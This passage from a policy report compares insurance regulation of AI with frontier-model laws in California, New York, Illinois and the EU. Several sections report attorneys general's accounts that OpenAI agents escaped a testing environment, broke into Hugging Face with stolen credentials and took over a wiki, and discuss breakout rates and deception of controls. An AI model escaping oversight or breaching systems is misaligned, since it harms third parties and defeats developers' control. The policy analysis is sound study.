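An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress. For insurance, these two routes carry different risks.

The administration's strongest argument in court would be constitutional. The Justice Department (2026) argued that SB 24-205 violated the Equal Protection Clause because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, and because it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The first argument could also apply to Colorado's insurance statute, which covers outcomes an insurer did not intend, while the second concerns a particular clause in SB 24-205. The McCarran-Ferguson Act protects state insurance law from general federal statutes, but not from the Constitution. In 1985 the Supreme Court applied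 the Equal Protection Clause to an Alabama tax that favored local insurers, and McCarran-Ferguson did not shield the tax.

The insurance statute would be easier to defend because its "reasonable correlation" test doesn't require equal prices. Still, an insurer could now borrow a federal argument to try to stop a testing rule, which gives the Division another reason to be cautious about adopting one.

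No court has ruled on the argument. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to pause the case, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines on April 27. Under that order, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules, including rules under a replacement law. The rules are due by January 1, so the case could resume early in 2027. EPIC thinks the new law may have made some or all of the claims moot, because it removed most of what xAI objected to.

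Congress could weaken state rules more, but its attempts have failed so far. The House passed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 with no exception for insurance, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House published a framework urging Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with its approach. A bipartisan House draft in June drew harsh criticism from members of both parties, Levy reported, and states introduced more AI bills than the year before.

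Under McCarran-Ferguson, the effect of any future federal bill would depend heavily on whether it mentions insurance. If it does not, Colorado's insurance regulation would probably survive. McCarran-Ferguson would not protect SB 26-189, so the duty on vendors to warn insurers about updates would be among the first provisions lost. If the bill named insurance, commissioners could lose their AI rules as well. They would probably keep the older laws on unfair claims handling and unfair discrimination, on which the NAIC's Model Bulletin relies, unless Congress overrode those too.

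### The NAIC's case and its critics

State commissioners base their case on their expertise and existing powers. In September 2026 they had to defend their system, though the dispute was about insurers' investments, not AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned whether state supervision was keeping up with insurers' growing ties to private credit, meaning loans from investment firms instead of banks. Federal prosecutors were investigating insurers controlled by Mark Walter, the head of Guggenheim Partners. Those insurers had disclosed that they failed to label more than $20 billion of their loans as affiliated.

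The NAIC replied that its recent reforms did not reflect "an insurance regulatory vacuum requiring enhanced federal guardrails", Insurance Journal reported. It cited a stricter definition of bonds, its power to challenge private credit ratings, and new reporting requirements. It declined to say whether regulators had acted against the insurers under investigation and referred questions to Delaware, whose regulators had failed to catch the error.

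The reply is partly fair, since regulators did tighten their standards, but it covers only the rules, and Warren was also concerned about whether anyone checks compliance. The loans are a useful warning for AI because the companies labeled them themselves, just as insurers rate the risk of their own AI models. A mistake by one lead state can then affect customers everywhere, although the damage is more limited for AI because every state can examine it.

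Critics of a patchwork of state AI laws are right that it raises costs, because a national insurer cannot comply everywhere by following one state's rules. Trump's argument that the patchwork slows American companies in their race with China is a weak reason to override insurance rules in particular. An underwriting score for Colorado drivers has little to do with that race, and insurers have long had to follow each state's law on prices and claims.

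The patchwork is also unfair to customers, whose protection depends on where they live. Federal preemption would fix that only if Congress put something in place of the state rules. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office can collect information, but it cannot license insurers or examine how they handle claims. Congress could instead set national minimum rules and leave state insurance commissioners to enforce them. It did this with the Affordable Care Act's limits on health insurance premiums, which state insurance departments enforce in most states.

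## Which lessons carry over to general AI systems

State insurance commissioners regulate AI in a single industry whose companies they already license. General AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents, are used in every industry, and their developers usually don't need permission to build or sell them. Anyone regulating those developers could still take five lessons from insurance: using a regulator that already has powers, holding the company that deploys a system responsible, requiring a written program first and tests later, inspecting companies in confidence, and letting states copy a shared text. Each lesson depends on conditions that existed in insurance long before machine learning, so it carries over only to the extent that AI developers meet those conditions too.

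### What insurance already had

| | Insurance | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A license from each state, which the commissioner can suspend | Usually none |
| Uses | A short list of decisions, such as accepting, pricing and paying | Open-ended; customers find new uses after release |
| Records of past harm | Decades of claims, losses and complaints | Few or none for the worst harms |
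| Legal standards | Laws on unfair discrimination and claims handling that predate AI | General laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination, with little on dangerous abilities |
| Who gets hurt | Mostly customers, in the state that regulates the sale | Possibly people who never used the system, in any country |

According to NAIC minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best told commissioners in August 2026 that AI does not create a separate category of risk for an insurer, because its errors show up in familiar areas such as underwriting, operations and legal exposure. An examiner can recognize an underpaid claim without understanding how a neural network works.

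General AI can do harm that fits no such category. In September 2026, 26 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to Congress about a July intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reported their account that OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. The 26 attorneys general also said the agents had taken over a German wiki site. Fifteen Republican attorneys general had written to OpenAI in August, citing an interim Hugging Face report of more than 17,000 attacker actions. They said Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and called the FBI before OpenAI realized its own technology was responsible.

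Actuaries had no data on earlier breakouts to estimate the chance of this one. One of the two victims was abroad, and neither was harmed by a product it had bought.

### A regulator that already has powers

Insurance commissioners could act on AI without new statutes because they already had powers over insurers and laws to enforce. Regulators in other supervised industries can do the same when a company uses a general model. A bank supervisor, for example, can question a bank about its lending chatbot regardless of who built the underlying model.

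Regulators can sometimes use existing powers directly against AI companies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images linked to its Grok tool. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, seven months before it could use its enforcement powers over AI models. It could do so because it already supervised X's platform. A developer that only sells access to a model may have no such supervisor.

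New York has come closest to giving AI developers a regulator like an insurance commissioner. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's insurers. The act covers "frontier models", general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs.

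The filing requirement is weaker than a license. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the act does not let the office reject a filing because a model is dangerous or the company's controls are poor. A company that never files owes $1,000 a day on top of its unpaid share. Over a year, the daily charge comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of $500 million.

An article in National Law Review predicted that developers would face examinations as intense as those the department gives financial companies, with detailed document requests and consent orders. The final RAISE Act supports only part of that forecast. The office can write rules that require more reporting, a power that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the law's main features. But the act has no examination clause like the ones in insurance law, so the department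 has no clear authority to inspect developers, despite its long experience of inspecting companies.

Some critics think the agencies already have too much power. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary on an earlier version of the act, objected to the authority that version gave the state's executive branch. The objection is stronger for general AI than for insurance. An insurance commissioner writing a rule on unfair discrimination can draw on an existing statutory ban and decades of court decisions interpreting the term, while New York's office will have far less law to work from.

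### The company that deploys the system

States hold an insurer responsible for a vendor's model because the insurer chose the model, can check its results, and holds a license that the state can revoke. The first two reasons also apply to many companies that use general AI. A hospital that uses a language model to summarize patients' records, for example, can check a sample of the summaries against the records.

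Holding the deployer responsible fails when the deployer is the one misusing the model. Prosecuting a hacker who used a model to break into a bank does little to change the model, and the next hacker can use it too. It also fails when nobody has deployed the system. According to the attorneys general, OpenAI's agents got out during a test, so there was no customer company to hold responsible.

Insurance rules can mostly ignore a pricing model that is still in development, since it hasn't priced anyone's policy yet. The frontier laws need to cover developers' internal use of their models as well. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material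 risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

That is a very high bar compared with insurance, where a department hears from a homeowner whose roof claim came up $3,000 short. Regulators will have a harder time preventing large failures if they never hear about small ones. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but most kinds count only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophe. No injuries from the July breach are publicly known. It may have been reportable in California only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test built to provoke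 that behavior, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Making only deployers responsible is also wasteful when the flaw is in the model. If 10,000 businesses each spend $2,000 checking one model for the same flaw, they spend $20 million on a check its developer could do once. But the developer can't check how the model handles each company's sewer-backup claims. It makes sense for developers to answer for what a model can do, whoever uses it, and for deployers to answer for how well it does the task they use it for. The EU's rules come fairly close to this. New York's act puts duties on developers but also preserves their right to argue that someone else caused the harm.

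### Written programs first, tests later

Colorado required insurers to set up governance frameworks while it was still debating how to test for discrimination. Starting with governance was defensible because the harm was familiar and often repairable. If a test later shows that a model overcharged Black customers, the company can pay them back.

California and New York both require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework on ten topics, including how they identify dangerous abilities, what safeguards they apply, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they respond to incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. But neither state sets the level of danger at which a developer must stop. Suppose one developer promises not to release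 any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and another promises to "consider additional safeguards". If both release such a model, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. Colorado's insurance regulation has some of the same weakness, but it does require every covered insurer to look for unfair discrimination by race.

Postponing tests is also harder to defend when no refund could repair the harm, and tests for rare disasters are less informative to begin with. An insurer can run a claims model on 10,000 past claims and count the mistakes. Now suppose a developer puts an agent through 1,000 trials and it never breaks out. The highest breakout rate r that fits this result, at 95% confidence, is given by:

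(1 − r)^1000 = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.003

At that rate, an agent that performed a million tasks a month could still break out 3,000 times a month. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure for a system with no fixed purpose. Developers therefore need to run far more trials than an insurer does, including some designed to provoke the failure, before a system gets internet access. Of the five lessons, "tests later" is the one I would least want copied for catastrophic risks.

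### A testing mandate without a supervisor

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the world's first law to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the law. The law covers private employers and city agencies that use certain software in hiring or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must compare the software's results by race and sex, and the employer must post the findings and tell applicants about the software.

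If the software passes 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 240 of 1,000 female applicants, the pass rates are 30% and 24%, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the city avoided the argument over thresholds that has stalled Colorado's testing rule.

Few employers visibly complied. In *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. These figures don't prove that the rest broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply, and one that decides it doesn't can legally post nothing. From outside, such an employer looks the same as one that uses no software or one that ignores the law.

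In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. Braidwood, the chief executive of GLACIS, writes that the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of calls about hiring software. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement and has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

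An insurance department has a list of licensed companies and can write to all of them. New York City has no list of employers that use hiring software, and rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so an agency that waits for complaints will get few. Still, the city has some published audits, while Colorado, which has an experienced supervisor, has yet to collect a test result under its draft rule. A testing mandate seems to need a supervisor to work, but having one doesn't guarantee agreement on the test.

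### Inspection in confidence

Insurers show examiners sensitive records because the law compels them to and usually keeps the records private. AI developers have even better reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help an attacker. California and New York already exempt incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests, but neither state's law gives officials the power to check what developers report.

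| | Legal force | Main duties | Who can examine the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Statute, in force since January 2026 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | Nobody under the act; the attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute, from January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours; ownership filing | Nobody under the act; the office can require more reports |
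| Illinois SB 315 | Statute, from January 2027 | Much the same, with the framework due in 2028 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its general-purpose code | Binding duties since August 2025; the code is voluntary | Documentation, and risk management for the most capable models | The Commission's AI Office, since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety team, outside auditor, internal controls, board review | An auditor that the company hires |

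The EU is the only one of the five to give a public official something like a commissioner's powers over developers. According to the European Commission, the AI Office can demand information, access a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. In serious cases, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Evaluations can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* This goes beyond the NAIC's Supplement, in which insurers describe their own tests.

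Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the general-purpose code, which describes ways to meet the Act's duties. The AI Office's powers come from the Act, so they also apply to developers that don't sign. Before using its formal powers, the Office prefers to raise concerns in private talks it calls "technical compliance dialogues". As with insurance departments, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the Office is solving problems quietly or overlooking them. Insurance examiners can at least compare claims errors with a benchmark rate, but there is no such benchmark for a model that might help build a weapon.

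Illinois chose private auditors in the law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law sets rules for auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's act originally required yearly audits too, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes, but the final version doesn't. The Illinois auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). So the developer that promised only to "consider" safeguards could pass its audit.

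The White House accord is weaker still. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that President Trump published it on September 29, 2026, with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord set no dates, but the companies have since accepted some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

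Auditors under the accord will start work before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The company also picks its auditor. A state insurance department chooses its examiners and can punish a refusal to cooperate, but the federal task force behind the accord can do neither. A June executive order on reviewing frontier models is also voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), which reported that Trump had canceled an earlier signing because he feared the order would hurt the American lead over China. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord's commitments binding. Letting the government choose the auditors and read their reports would do more for safety than adding more promises.

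### Copying a shared text

The NAIC's Model Bulletin spread to about half the states because every state had a commissioner who could issue it, similar insurance statutes to base it on, and a seat in the organization that wrote it. States have no such organization for AI in general, but they have still copied one another. Illinois took the definitions and thresholds in its law from California's and New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three states' laws have become a national standard in practice, since developers of the most advanced models operate in those states and nationwide.

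States may need a shared text less for general AI systems than for insurance, because one large state's AI rules can also protect many people elsewhere. A developer usually releases one model everywhere, so a safeguard it adds for California also protects people in Ohio. A car insurer sets separate prices in each state, so California's insurance rules don't help Ohio drivers.

States that copy one another's laws also copy the mistakes. All three define a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold, so a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power escapes all three laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but each legislature would have to act on them separately. None of the three states gave its officials examination powers, either.

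Enforcing rules across borders is a bigger problem. Licensing gives a commissioner power over out-of-state insurers, but anyone can download an open model from a foreign developer that has no office or assets in the United States. California's attorney general could sue such a developer, but would have trouble collecting a penalty. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress reported that at least one Chinese AI lab had disclosed an incident similar to OpenAI's, and they asked for international cooperation as well as federal law.

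### Sectoral, horizontal and mixed regulation

Scholars were arguing over whether to regulate AI by industry or across industries well before the frontier laws. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese defended specialized regulators in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023), arguing that algorithms differ so much in their design and uses that many agencies will have to regulate them, each in its own field. Insurance supports his point about uses, since it takes someone who knows insurance to see that a ZIP code can be both a real risk factor and a proxy for race. But no agency's field includes a model's ability to escape from a test, and the New York City law shows how little can happen when the enforcer has few tools and little experience with the technology.

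In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency that would review the most dangerous algorithms before they reached the market, as the FDA does with drugs. His best argument is that lawsuits come too late for harms that are severe and hard to trace. But drug reviewers judge a product against a particular disease, and a general model has no equivalent. A review before release would also have come too late for the July breach, because the agents had already escaped by then. The agency would therefore need authority over training and internal testing too.

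Mixed designs try to keep specialist regulators without leaving gaps between them. Alex Engler's *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* (Brookings Institution, 2023) proposes that Congress give existing agencies common new powers, including subpoenas for information about algorithms and authority to write rules for the most important ones. This would address the insurance commissioners' main weakness, their lack of power over vendors. It would do less about models whose dangers fall outside every agency's field, and an agency without data scientists would learn little from a subpoena.

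Another version sets a minimum for every company and leaves stricter rules to industry supervisors. The EU's AI Act, which financial supervisors will normally enforce for insurers and banks, comes close to this. The strongest argument for a general minimum is that it protects people in industries with no effective supervisor. But companies such as Colorado's home insurers can be excused from the general law without being covered by their supervisor's AI rule. Legislators could avoid this by excusing a company only from duties that its supervisor's rules already match, as Colorado's 2024 law tried to do for banks.

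Politicians are split along similar lines. The White House's March 2026 framework would override state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). That would leave federal oversight to existing agencies, none of which licenses AI developers. The 26 attorneys general instead asked Congress for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, with state officials free to enforce both federal and state law.

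A mixed design fits the insurance evidence best, if it includes an examiner for developers. The examiner would test what a model can do before and after release, sector supervisors would check how companies use it, and general minimum rules would cover uses that no supervisor oversees. The cost would be considerable, and the regulators would have to share their findings. If the examiner found that an update had made a model unreliable at reading insurance policies, insurance commissioners would need to know within days.
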